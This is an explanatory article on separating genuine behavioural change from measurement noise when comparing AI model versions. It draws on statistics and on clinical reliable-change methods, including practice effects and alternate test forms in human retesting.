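# Telling real behavioral change from measurement noise across successive AI model versions

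## Why two versions of a model get different scores

Developers of AI models bring out new versions often and test each one against its predecessor. A higher score usually passes for an improvement and a lower one for a step back, yet scores also move when the model's behavior has stayed the same. Suppose a test has 500 questions worth one point each. The old version answers 310 correctly and scores 62.0%. The new version answers 322 correctly, earns half a point on one more, and scores 64.5%. Five things could explain the 2.5 points, alone or in combination:

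1. The new version behaves differently on questions of this kind.
2. A model's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and more of them happened to come out right this time. This is answer noise.
3. These 500 questions happen to suit the new version better than another 500 of the same kind would. This is question noise.
4. The evaluator changed the measuring instrument, meaning the prompt, the software that runs the model, or the judge that grades the answers.
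5. The new version's training data already contained the questions or close copies of them.

### What evaluators compare

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A version is one fixed set of weights, whether released to the public or only saved partway through training. A company can change the weights without changing the product name, so the name alone does not identify the version.

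Each question, task or scenario in a test is an item, and a run is one pass through the test in which the model answers each item once. The score is normally the share of items answered correctly, though some tests give partial credit. A model often gives different answers to the same item, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several attempts at each one.

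### Why the same model answers differently

Most of this variation is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

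A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

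The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a machine that keeps three would store 1,230 plus 23.4 as 1,250. Because it rounds after each addition, the order of the additions affects the total. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. When the researchers rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 responses matched. The new calculation was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

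*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items of a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, the model always gets an item right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. The answers no longer vary, but the items' chances of success differ far more than before, so the score depends more heavily on which items the test includes.

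### Why the choice of questions matters

Question noise would remain even if a model always gave the same answer to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that never change their answers and get 50 and 52 right on a test of 100 true-or-false questions. If each model had an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, its score would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is poor evidence that the second model is better.

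Whether question noise matters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about the fixed set, as with a driving-theory exam whose questions are public, can ignore question noise. Most evaluators want to know about the larger population, and two versions can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence for a difference across that population is weak.

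Two sets of questions can also produce the same average score with different mixes of the two kinds of noise. The NIST researchers looked at two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models scored about 83% on each. On the table problems, the models answered any given question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic problems, and extra questions more with the table problems.

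### Changes outside the model

A model's score depends on how it is prompted, hosted, and graded, as well as on its weights. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that reordering the worked examples in a prompt can alone change how models rank. Companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can take in, or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory. A new judge may also grade the same answers more strictly than the old one did.

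Hardware can also change a model's score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model on a 2024 high-school mathematics contest under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The software always chose the most probable token. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 settings reached 9%. With a 32-bit format, it was almost zero. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points, and the effect on a longer test could well be smaller. An evaluator who changed chips between versions could mistake the effect of the new hardware for an improvement in the model.

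Even an unchanged test can give misleading scores. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes grading errors in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, where the answer "$7" counted as correct and "$7.00" as wrong. A new model version that wrote prices differently would gain or lose points even if its arithmetic were unchanged.

Earlier exposure to the test items can raise a model's score even when the test is sound, and the answers may really have improved. Training on the test items, known as contamination, can let a model reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Truong and colleagues compare this with testing in schools, where it is also hard to separate learning from the effects of being tested.

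### Random and systematic error

The measurement vocabulary from the JCGM, an international committee on metrology, divides measurement error into two parts. Random error varies unpredictably between repeated measurements and is usually assumed to average zero over endless repeats. Systematic error is the rest. Averaging a hundred readings may give quite a good result if a thermometer's error is random, but it won't remove the systematic error of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

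Answer noise and question noise are both random errors, but different kinds of repetition reduce them. Running the same 500 items more times averages out answer noise but doesn't change question noise, which only more items, or different ones, can reduce. Miller works out a case with right-or-wrong items where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. In that case, two runs instead of one cut the total variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

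A changed instrument and earlier exposure usually produce systematic error. If a new prompt adds 2 points to the score in every run, averaging a thousand runs makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the 2-point error. The same cause can produce either random or systematic error. Rounding differences that vary with server load are random, but if the two versions ran on different types of chip, rounding can shift one version's score in the same direction every run.

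### Putting numbers on chance

Variance is the average squared distance of individual results from their mean. In the old version's run, 310 items scored 1, which is 0.38 above the mean of 0.62, and 190 items scored 0, which is 0.62 below it. Squaring those distances and averaging over all 500 items gives a variance of about 0.236. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 0.49.

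The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless repetition would settle on. Miller's formula divides the variance by the number of items and takes the square root:

standard error = √(0.236 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

This standard error accounts for both answer noise and question noise, assuming the questions are independent draws from a larger pool. It does not account for a changed prompt or a leaked test. Ten questions about the same passage are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

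A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the old version's interval runs from 57.7% to 66.3%. If evaluators computed many such intervals and the assumptions behind them held, about 95% would contain the true value.

The difference between the versions is less certain than either score because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 3.0 points here. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point gain therefore runs from about −3.5 to +8.5. This calculation assumes that the two runs used separate sets of questions. If they used the same questions, an evaluator can usually get a narrower interval by comparing the versions question by question.

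A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference and every other assumption held. For the 2.5-point gain, it is about 0.41, meaning that two equally good versions would show a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in roughly 41% of such comparisons. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

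Statistical power is the probability that a test produces a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. If the new version were truly 2.5 points better, this comparison would have a power of about 13%. Raising power to the customary 80% would take about 5,800 items.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the scores of the same subjects on two occasions, when nothing about them should have changed. Perfect agreement in the pattern of scores gives 1 and no relation gives 0. Suppose five models score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on Monday and 52, 54, 61, 63 and 70 on Tuesday, which gives a correlation of 0.98. If the models were closer together on Monday, at 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, the same shifts would give Tuesday scores of 62, 60, 63, 61 and 64, and the correlation would drop to 0.50. Successive versions of a model are often this close, so a test that reliably separates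 strong models from weak ones may still be unable to separate this month's version from last month's. A high correlation also doesn't rule out systematic error, because adding 3 points to every Tuesday score would leave it unchanged.

### Change, importance and cause

Clinical neuropsychologists use a reliable change index to judge whether a patient who takes a test twice has really changed. The index is the score change divided by the standard error of the difference, and the conventional threshold is 1.96. For the two model versions, the index is only about 0.8, which is weak evidence of a change. It is also no evidence that the versions are equal, since the confidence interval still includes a gain of 8 points.

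Whether a change is large enough to matter is a separate question that depends on how the model is used. On a test with 50,000 independent items, a rise from 62.0% to 62.7% would have a p-value of about 0.02, but few users might notice it. On the 500-item test, a fall of 5 points would have a p-value of about 0.11, but if the test covered drug doses, a hospital should still take the fall seriously. People with statistical training also confuse the two questions. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found that treating significance as practical importance was a common error. Confidence intervals reduced some misreadings, but error rates stayed high.

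*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value depends on all the assumptions behind the calculation, and that a very small one does not identify which of them is false. For two model versions, the assumptions include that the prompt and judge stayed the same, that neither version had seen the test items, and that the evaluator did not run the test several times and publish the best result. If the gain had been 10 points, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but a violation of any of the other assumptions could still explain it.

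The three questions can also have different answers. If a judge became more lenient, the score rose without any change in the model's behavior. If the new version had memorized the items, its behavior on them did change, perhaps by a lot, but the gain may not carry over to new items. An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone and needs to know what else differed between the two runs. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping full logs and recording the model version, the provider, the exact test code, the prompts and the settings.

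## The reliable change index and its corrections

The reliable change index of 0.8 for the two model versions used a standard error computed from 500 separate answers. A clinician who retests a patient usually has only two total scores, one from before treatment and one from after, which don't show how much the score would vary if nothing had changed. Clinicians therefore estimate that variation using data from other people, and most later corrections to the index address problems this creates.

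### From measurement error to an index

In classical test theory, the standard theory of psychological measurement, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, builds the index up from that assumption. When a group of people takes a test, the scores differ partly because the people differ and partly because of error. If the group takes the test again and nobody has changed, the true scores recur but the errors do not. The test-retest correlation r therefore equals the share of the variance that comes from true scores, and the remaining share, 1 − r, comes from error. Multiplying the variance by that share and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one score:

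SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the group's scores. A difference between two scores contains two errors, so its standard error is larger:

S_diff = √2 × SEM

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divided a patient's change by this quantity:

RCI = (X2 − X1) / S_diff

In their example, a psychotherapy patient scores 32.5 before treatment and 47.5 afterwards on a test with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The SEM is 7.5 × √0.20, or 3.35 points, and S_diff is 4.74. The 15-point gain gives an index of 3.16, well above 1.96. Any change of more than 9.3 points counts as reliable. The threshold would fall to 6.6 points with a reliability of 0.90 and rise to 13.1 with a reliability of 0.60.

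### Reliable change and recovery

A patient can improve reliably and still be ill, so Jacobson and Truax added a second criterion, that the final score must also fall in the normal range. They called a change clinically significant only if it met both criteria.

Jacobson and Truax offered three cutoffs for counting a patient as recovered. In the example, untreated patients average 40 and healthy people 60, with an SD of 7.5 in both groups. The first cutoff is two standard deviations above the patients' mean, at 55. The second is two standard deviations below the healthy mean, at 45. The third is halfway between the two means, at 50, and Jacobson and Truax preferred it for groups whose scores overlap, as these do. The patient who finished at 47.5 passes only the cutoff of 45. This person has reliably improved but, by the preferred cutoff, has not recovered.

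Of 30 couples who had marital therapy, 33% recovered according to a relationship questionnaire, 30% improved reliably without recovering, and 37% did neither. Because final scores also contain measurement error, Jacobson and Truax drew a band of about 10 points on either side of the cutoff. Fourteen couples fell inside it, and treating them as unclassifiable cut the recovered share to 20%.

Other researchers use the minimal clinically important difference as the threshold, which is the smallest change that a patient considers important. Conradi, Behrens and colleagues (2020) used it for questionnaires in *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery*.

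### Subtracting the practice effect

The original index assumes that an unchanged person's expected gain is zero. On tests of memory and reasoning, people often do better the second time simply because they have taken the test before. In 1993 Chelune and colleagues proposed subtracting the average gain of a control group that took the test twice without treatment. Huang, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, write the formula as follows, with M1 and M2 for the control group's two means:

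RCI = [(X2 − X1) − (M2 − M1)] / S_diff

Subtracting the expected practice gain can expose a decline that practice had hidden. Murray, Vollmer and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*, give the example of a test on which healthy people gain 2 points at the second sitting and a change must reach just under 2 points to count as reliable. A patient whose score falls from 9 to 8 has lost 1 point, which is within the measurement error. But compared with the expected 2-point gain, the patient is 3 points down, which is a reliable decline.

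Subtracting the control group's average gain makes the result depend on that group too. Huang and colleagues used 25 healthy volunteers as controls for 85 patients with a narrowed artery in the neck. The standard error of an average gain from 25 people is one fifth of the standard deviation of their individual gains, so chance in the control group alone could easily move every patient's index by 0.2. The method also subtracts the same amount from everyone, although less impaired people may gain more from practice.

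### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people who score far below average to score higher on a retest, and of people who score far above average to score lower, even if nothing about them has changed. It happens because a very low score usually reflects both low ability and bad luck, and only the ability carries over to the retest.

The size of regression to the mean depends on the test's reliability. In Jacobson and Truax's example, patients average 40 and the reliability is 0.80, so patients who haven't changed should on average score 80% as far from the mean at the retest as they did at first. Someone who first scored 32.5, 7.5 points below the mean, should score about 34, 6 points below it, and someone who first scored 25 should score about 28.

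McSweeny and colleagues, also in 1993, built this into the index. They fitted a straight line to a control group's two sets of scores and used it to predict each patient's retest score from the first one. The numerator becomes the difference between the actual and predicted retest scores. The denominator is the standard error of prediction, the typical distance of retest scores from the line:

predicted X2 = a + b × X1

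RCI = (X2 − predicted X2) / SEP, where SEP ≈ SD2 × √(1 − r²)

Here a and b are the line's intercept and slope, and SD2 is the standard deviation of the retest scores. If SD2 is also 7.5 and there is no practice effect, SEP is 4.5. The patient who rose from 32.5 to 47.5 beat the prediction by 13.5 points, for an index of 3.0 instead of 3.16. For more extreme starting scores the verdict can change:

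| First score | Retest score | Simple index | Predicted retest | Regression index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 2.11 (reliable) | 28 | 1.56 (not reliable) |
| 55 | 61 | 1.27 (not reliable) | 52 | 2.00 (reliable) |

The regression line also accounts for practice effects that depend on the starting score, and researchers can add age, education or the time between tests as further predictors. Conradi and colleagues computed both practice-adjusted indices and regression norms from 47 people who had epilepsy surgery. Agreement between the two methods was only moderate on average and ranged from slight to almost perfect across tests. Many of these tests had retest reliabilities below 0.5, and the less reliable a test is, the more the two predictions differ. Murray and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether and how to correct for regression to the mean.

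### The dispute over the standard error

Several formulas for the denominator have gone by the name S_diff. Jacobson and Truax used the spread of scores at the first test only. Maassen (2005), in *Reliable change assessment in sport concussion research*, preferred a version that uses the spread at both tests. Temkin and colleagues, and later Collie and colleagues, used the standard deviation of the changes actually observed in a control group. The choice matters most when the spread differs between the two tests, as it did for 56 healthy people who took a set of concussion tests twice:

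| Standard error | Formula | Reaction time (seconds) | Symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and Truax | √[2 × SD1² × (1 − r)] | 0.056 | 5.65 |
| Maassen's preference | √[(SD1² + SD2²) × (1 − r)] | 0.049 | 7.17 |
| Observed changes | √(SD1² + SD2² − 2 × r × SD1 × SD2) | 0.054 | 7.66 |
| Regression | SD2 × √(1 − r²), approximately | 0.039 | 7.72 |

An athlete whose symptom score rose by 12 points would have an index of 2.1 with the first formula and 1.7 with the second.

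Maassen argues that the denominator should contain only the random error in one person's scores. Observed changes in a control group also reflect real differences between people, because some gain more from practice than others. Including those differences widens the range of changes that count as error, so a doctor could miss a lingering impairment and let a concussed athlete return to play too soon. *Standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, a reply to Maassen's earlier work, objects that this "classical approach" gives poor estimates. The two sides partly answer different questions. Maassen asks whether error alone could have produced a person's change, while the standard deviation of observed changes shows how unusual that change would be among healthy people.

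For one test, Temkin's group also found the range that actually held the middle 90% of healthy people's changes, which was 0.48 wide. Maassen's formula gave a width of 0.67 and the observed-changes formula 0.83, so both were too wide, though Maassen's was closer. In a commentary printed with the article, Hinton-Bayre prefers the regression method in most circumstances, because almost no test is perfectly reliable and so regression to the mean is nearly always present. Hinton-Bayre also reports that three of the methods had roughly equal false alarm rates in a sample of 43 people, and considers the practical differences minor.

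### Error that varies with ability

All the formulas so far give everyone who takes a test the same standard error. A test of easy questions measures a weak student better than a strong one, who gets nearly everything right. Item response theory models each item separately, so it can account for this. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Each item supplies information equal to α² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the person has an even chance of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 50 items and an α of 1, it is about 0.28 for someone with an even chance on every item and 0.65 for someone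 with a 95% chance on every item. The index then uses the error at each of the two ability levels:

RCI = (θ2 − θ1) / √(SE1² + SE2²)

Murray and colleagues compared the item response index with the ordinary one on 535 people in Scotland who read aloud 50 irregularly spelled words at about age 76 and again at about 79. They found 6 reliable declines with the ordinary index, corrected for the average change, and 48 with the item response index. Seven people classed as changed under the ordinary index showed no reliable change under the item response index. Most of the extra declines appeared because the test measures some ability levels more precisely than the ordinary formula assumes. Nobody knows which of these people had truly declined, so the comparison doesn't show which method was right. Item response methods also require the answer to every item, and in an earlier simulation they had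 no advantage on tests with fewer than 20 items.

### How the cutoff decides the verdict

Researchers who use the formula must still choose a cutoff. Busch, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults*, calculated cutoffs for people with mutations in PTEN, a tumor-suppressing gene whose mutations can also occur with autism. Thirty-five of them took a working-memory test twice, a year apart. The SD was 25.6 and the reliability 0.93, which gives an S_diff of about 9.6 points. The average score fell by 2.8 points.

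The researchers multiplied S_diff by 1.28 for 80% confidence and by 1.64 for 90%, then shifted both ranges down by the average change. A gain must reach 10 points to count as reliable at 80% confidence and 13 points at 90%. A child who gains 12 points has an index of about 1.5, which counts as reliable change at 80% but not at 90%. At the conventional 95%, the gain would have to reach about 16 points.

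The correction for average change also matters here, because without it the child's index would be 1.25, just short of even the 80% cutoff. The average fall comes from only 35 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to slightly above zero, so the data do not rule out a correction of zero.

A lower cutoff detects more real changes but also produces more false alarms. If errors follow a normal distribution, 20% of unchanged people will fall outside the 80% range and 5% outside the 95% range. Huang and colleagues used a cutoff of 1.0, which about 32% of unchanged people would exceed in either direction. Blampied recommends a cutoff below 1.96 for conditions such as degenerative disease, where hardly anyone would count as reliably improved at 1.96.

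### Why "no reliable change" does not mean "no change"

Jacobson and colleagues labeled a patient whose index falls between −1.96 and 1.96 "indeterminate". On their example test, a patient who truly improves by 5 points has only about an 18% chance of showing a reliable gain. Lowering the cutoff to 1.28 raises that chance to about 41%. With the 1.96 cutoff, a true improvement has to reach about 13 points before the index detects it 80% of the time.

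An index near zero is compatible with a wide range of true changes. On this test, a measured gain of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +10, which includes changes that any therapist would care about. Showing that a patient has stayed the same requires a much more precise test and a chosen threshold below which a change doesn't matter.

### Which models would form the reference population?

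To apply the clinical formula to AI models, an evaluator needs an r and an SD from some group of models, and no group is an obvious choice. It could be every model on a public leaderboard, models of similar size, or earlier versions from the same developer, and each would give different figures. A similar problem arises when testing people. Blampied points out that the SEM depends on the sample and is not a fixed property of a test.

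In the five-model example in the previous section, the test-retest correlation was 0.98 for the widely spread models and 0.50 for the closely matched ones. The SEM is almost the same for both groups, at 1.06 and 1.12 points, because the closely matched models' smaller SD offsets their lower correlation. But the SEM can be badly wrong if an evaluator takes r from one group and SD from the other. Combining the correlation of 0.98 with the SD of the closely matched models gives an SEM of 0.21, about a fifth of the correct value, and ordinary noise would then look like reliable change.

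This mistake is easy to make with published reliability figures for models because they often measure something other than the reliability of total scores across models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) ran questionnaires five times on each of nine models and correlated the runs across the items or dimensions within each model. That correlation shows whether a model's answers follow the same pattern in each run, but it cannot be combined with the spread of total scores across models. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), many studies treat one model's answers to varied prompts as the population. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a reliability coefficient of 0.52 that seemed to describe a judge but came largely from the set of answers being graded,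 and a judge that made no errors would have produced the same value.

### Rerunning a model instead

Classical test theory defines a true score as the average score over infinitely many independent repetitions of a test. People cannot repeat a test independently because they remember the questions, learn and get tired. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes how theorists got around this by imagining a Mr. Brown. An interviewer repeatedly asks him whether he favors the United Nations and washes his brain after each answer so that his answers are independent. His true score is the proportion of favorable answers.

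Evaluators can actually carry out this procedure with a language model. Testing does not alter the weights, so a new session starts with no memory of the last one unless the software carries over saved conversations. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) judged the usual two-week retest unsuitable for models and instead had each model complete the questionnaire many times independently. The runs still differ because of sampling and rounding, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists unannounced model updates as another cause.

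The spread of scores over repeated runs estimates the error of one run without any r or SD from other models. Suppose the standard deviation across runs is 1.2 points for the old version and 1.6 for the new one. The standard error of the difference between single runs is √(1.2² + 1.6²), or 2.0 points, so the 2.5-point gain has an index of 1.25. If the gain is instead the difference between averages of ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.63 and the index rises to about 4. With only ten runs per version, the standard deviations are uncertain, so the 95% cutoff should be about 2.1 instead of 1.96.

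This index accounts only for answer noise, so it applies only to these 500 items. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), for example, some models produced identical output in every run, giving a test-retest correlation of 1.00. In the clinical formula, that correlation makes the SEM zero, so even a one-item gain produces an infinite index. The researchers called this result "code-stability" and distinguished it from agreement between two different forms of a test. To allow for question noise, an evaluator still needs either a second set of items or a standard error that treats the items as a sample, such as the 3.0-point error in the previous section.

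### What evaluators can drop and what they still need

Rerunning each version measures its spread directly, so an evaluator doesn't need a borrowed reliability estimate or the assumption that everyone's error is the same size. It also removes much of the dispute over the standard error, because repeated runs of one version contain no differences between people that could inflate the estimate. The evaluator doesn't have to subtract a practice effect either, because the model learns nothing from the first run.

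A control is still necessary because the testing setup may have changed since the old version's first test. The simplest control is the old version itself. Suppose it averaged 62.0% in the spring and 63.5% when the evaluator reruns it with the current software, while the new version averages 64.5%. The setup then accounts for 1.5 points of the apparent 2.5-point gain, leaving 1.0 point for the new version. This is Chelune's subtraction with the old version as the control group, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the new setup raises both versions' scores equally. It is also impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old version.

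Rerunning the old version does not correct for contamination, because any test items in the new version's training data affect only the new version. The ideal control would be a model trained identically to the new version but without those items. Evaluators rarely have one, so they need items that neither version could have seen.

Regression to the mean also occurs whenever someone picks a version because of its score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good training checkpoints, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above that checkpoint's true level on average, so the checkpoint will tend to score about 3 points lower on a fresh test even though it has not changed. The developer needs new items to measure how much of the lead came from questions that happened to suit the chosen checkpoint.

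The second clinical criterion also needs a replacement, since there is no healthy population of models whose range a new version could enter. An evaluator can instead set a required score based on the model's intended use. Suppose a hospital requires 95% accuracy on questions about drug doses, and a new version raises the score from 90% to 96% on two separate sets of 500 questions. The index is about 3.7, so the improvement is reliable. But the 95% confidence interval for the new score runs from about 94.3% to 97.7%, so the hospital cannot yet be confident that the model meets its requirement.

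## What retest studies in people show about practice and alternate forms

Clinicians need to know how much people gain from having taken a test before so that they can correct a patient's score for practice. Research on these gains, called practice or retest effects, is also useful for models whose training data contained a test, because it separates memory of particular answers from skill at a type of test. New items remove the benefit of remembered answers, but much of the skill carries over.

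### How much people gain

Researchers express retest gains in standard deviations (SD) of the scores so they can compare different tests. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, pooled 50 studies with 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 SD, or about 4 points on an IQ scale. Calamia, Markon and Tranel (2012), in *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around*, combined nearly 1,600 results from common neuropsychological tests and found average gains of 0.16 to 0.34 SD, depending on the ability tested.

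For one patient, a gain of 0.26 SD is small beside measurement error. On a test with a reliability of 0.80, a change must exceed about 1.24 SD to count as reliable. But practice pushes most people's scores in the same direction, so averaging over a large group doesn't remove it, and the gains accumulate. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, combined 68 studies of healthy people who took tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it:

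| Test session | Samples | Gain since first session (SD) | Gain since previous session (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 95 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3rd | 29 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 4th | 16 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 5th | 12 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 6th | 6 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 6 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

The gains in the last column don't add up to the totals because they come from different sets of results. Gains after the fourth session were not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that scores had reached a plateau. The evidence for that is thin, since the 95% confidence interval for the fifth session's gain runs from about −0.02 to 0.22 SD, which includes a gain as large as the previous one. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), a much larger analysis covering a wider range of abilities in 153,185 people, found no further gains after the third test. Speed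 may take longer to level off, since people were still getting faster at the fourth session in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018).

Practice effects fade slowly. In the working-memory studies, the expected gain was 0.32 SD for an immediate retest and shrank by about 0.005 SD per week. At that rate, it would disappear in 64 weeks. Earlier estimates for other tests range from about two to thirteen years for the effect to disappear.

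### Eighteen months on one form

The Symbol Digit Modalities Test (SDMT) is the most widely used cognitive test for people with multiple sclerosis. Patients see a key that pairs symbols with numbers and have 90 seconds to name the numbers that match a long series of symbols. Novakova, Rosenstein and colleagues studied the records of 71 Swedish patients who took the same form of this test about once a month, 28 times on average (*Plateau of practice effects and noise with repeat SDMT testing*, 2025). Their clinics used it to screen for a rare brain infection linked to the patients' medication.

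The researchers fitted a line in which scores rose by 0.54 points per test until the 18th test, about a year and a half after the first, and then stayed flat. Each gain is well within the noise, since two consecutive scores had to differ by about 8 points to count as a reliable change at 90% confidence. But over 17 retests the gains add up to about 9 points, enough for practice alone to raise a patient's score past that threshold even if their condition hasn't changed.

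The timing of the plateau is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 14.4 to 20.6 tests, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the middle half of the estimates ran from 11 to 35. Leaving out patients with extreme scores moved the plateau to 24 tests. A quarter of the patients took the test fewer than 15 times, so the later scores come from a smaller group that may differ from the original one. The researchers could not locate plateaus for individual patients.

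Novakova and colleagues also asked whether frequent testing makes it easier to detect decline. They compared the monthly group with 380 patients who took the test about once a year, and counted a decline when a score fell by at least 8 points and stayed down for three months. They found declines in 12.9% of the monthly group and 43.4% of the annual group, but they had followed the annual group for more than twice as long. After they adjusted for this and other differences, the odds of finding a decline were 1.66 times as high with annual testing. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.7 to 4.0, so either schedule could be better at detecting decline.

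The comparison also confounds testing frequency with test form, because the monthly group always used the same key while the annual group switched between keys. Practice on a single key may have hidden declines that monthly testing would otherwise have caught.

### Remembering answers and learning the test

Item-specific practice is memory of particular questions and their answers. Test-specific practice is everything else that helps with a test of that type, such as understanding the instructions, feeling less anxious, and knowing which strategies work. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews evidence that retest gains do not extend to broader abilities, which counts against a third possible explanation, that the underlying ability has improved.

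A prominent explanation of gains from test-specific practice is that people refine their strategies. They try several ways of solving the items, notice which ones work, and use those more often. This works best on items they find fairly easy, which leave them spare attention. Strategy refinement would therefore explain why more able people, who find more of the items easy, tend to gain more from a retest.

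The balance between the two kinds of practice differs from test to test. In an earlier study that Novakova and colleagues describe, multiple sclerosis patients took the symbol test monthly for 26 months. They gained 1.2 points per test in the first six months and 0.4 points per test after that. When the researchers gave them a new key after two years, their scores fell back to the starting level, apparently because they had learned the old pairs of symbols and numbers.

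Scores can also rise when there are no answers to remember. One Card Learning, a computerized memory test, uses a new random series of playing cards each time. Aschenbrenner, Hassenstab and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid or Embrace?*, found that healthy people in an Alzheimer's drug trial improved on it anyway. The researchers suggest that people learned to organize the cards, perhaps by suit or into poker hands. Participants did not improve on most of the other computerized tests in the trial, which also used random material.

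### What alternate forms remove

An alternate form of a test uses different items to measure the same ability at the same difficulty. According to Sommer and Arendasy, the average retest gain in meta-analyses is 0.37 to 0.42 SD on identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 SD on alternate forms. More than half of the gain remains when the items change, which is consistent with alternate forms mainly removing the effect of practice on specific items.

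The size of the reduction depends on how much the new items differ from the old ones. Test designers distinguish the features that make an item hard from surface features that don't affect its difficulty. In an arithmetic word problem, the number of steps might affect difficulty, while the names of the people in the story are surface features. When only surface features change, people often gain almost as much as they do on an identical form, because the same strategy still works.

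This may explain why alternate forms made almost no difference in the working-memory studies, where people gained 0.32 SD on identical forms and 0.30 SD on alternate ones. Many alternate forms of these tests probably contain the same digits or letters in a new order, so people have few answers to remember. The comparison is rough, because the studies did not report which form they used for nearly half of the results, and some types of test appeared mostly in one form.

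Memory tests for older adults show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the test form. In *Practice Effects on Story Memory and List Learning Tests*, Gavett, Gurnani and colleagues (2016) followed 289 people aged 51 and over, some healthy and others with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. At each annual visit, participants heard a short story and a list of 12 words, and recalled both immediately and again after a delay. The story was the same at every visit, but the list alternated between two versions.

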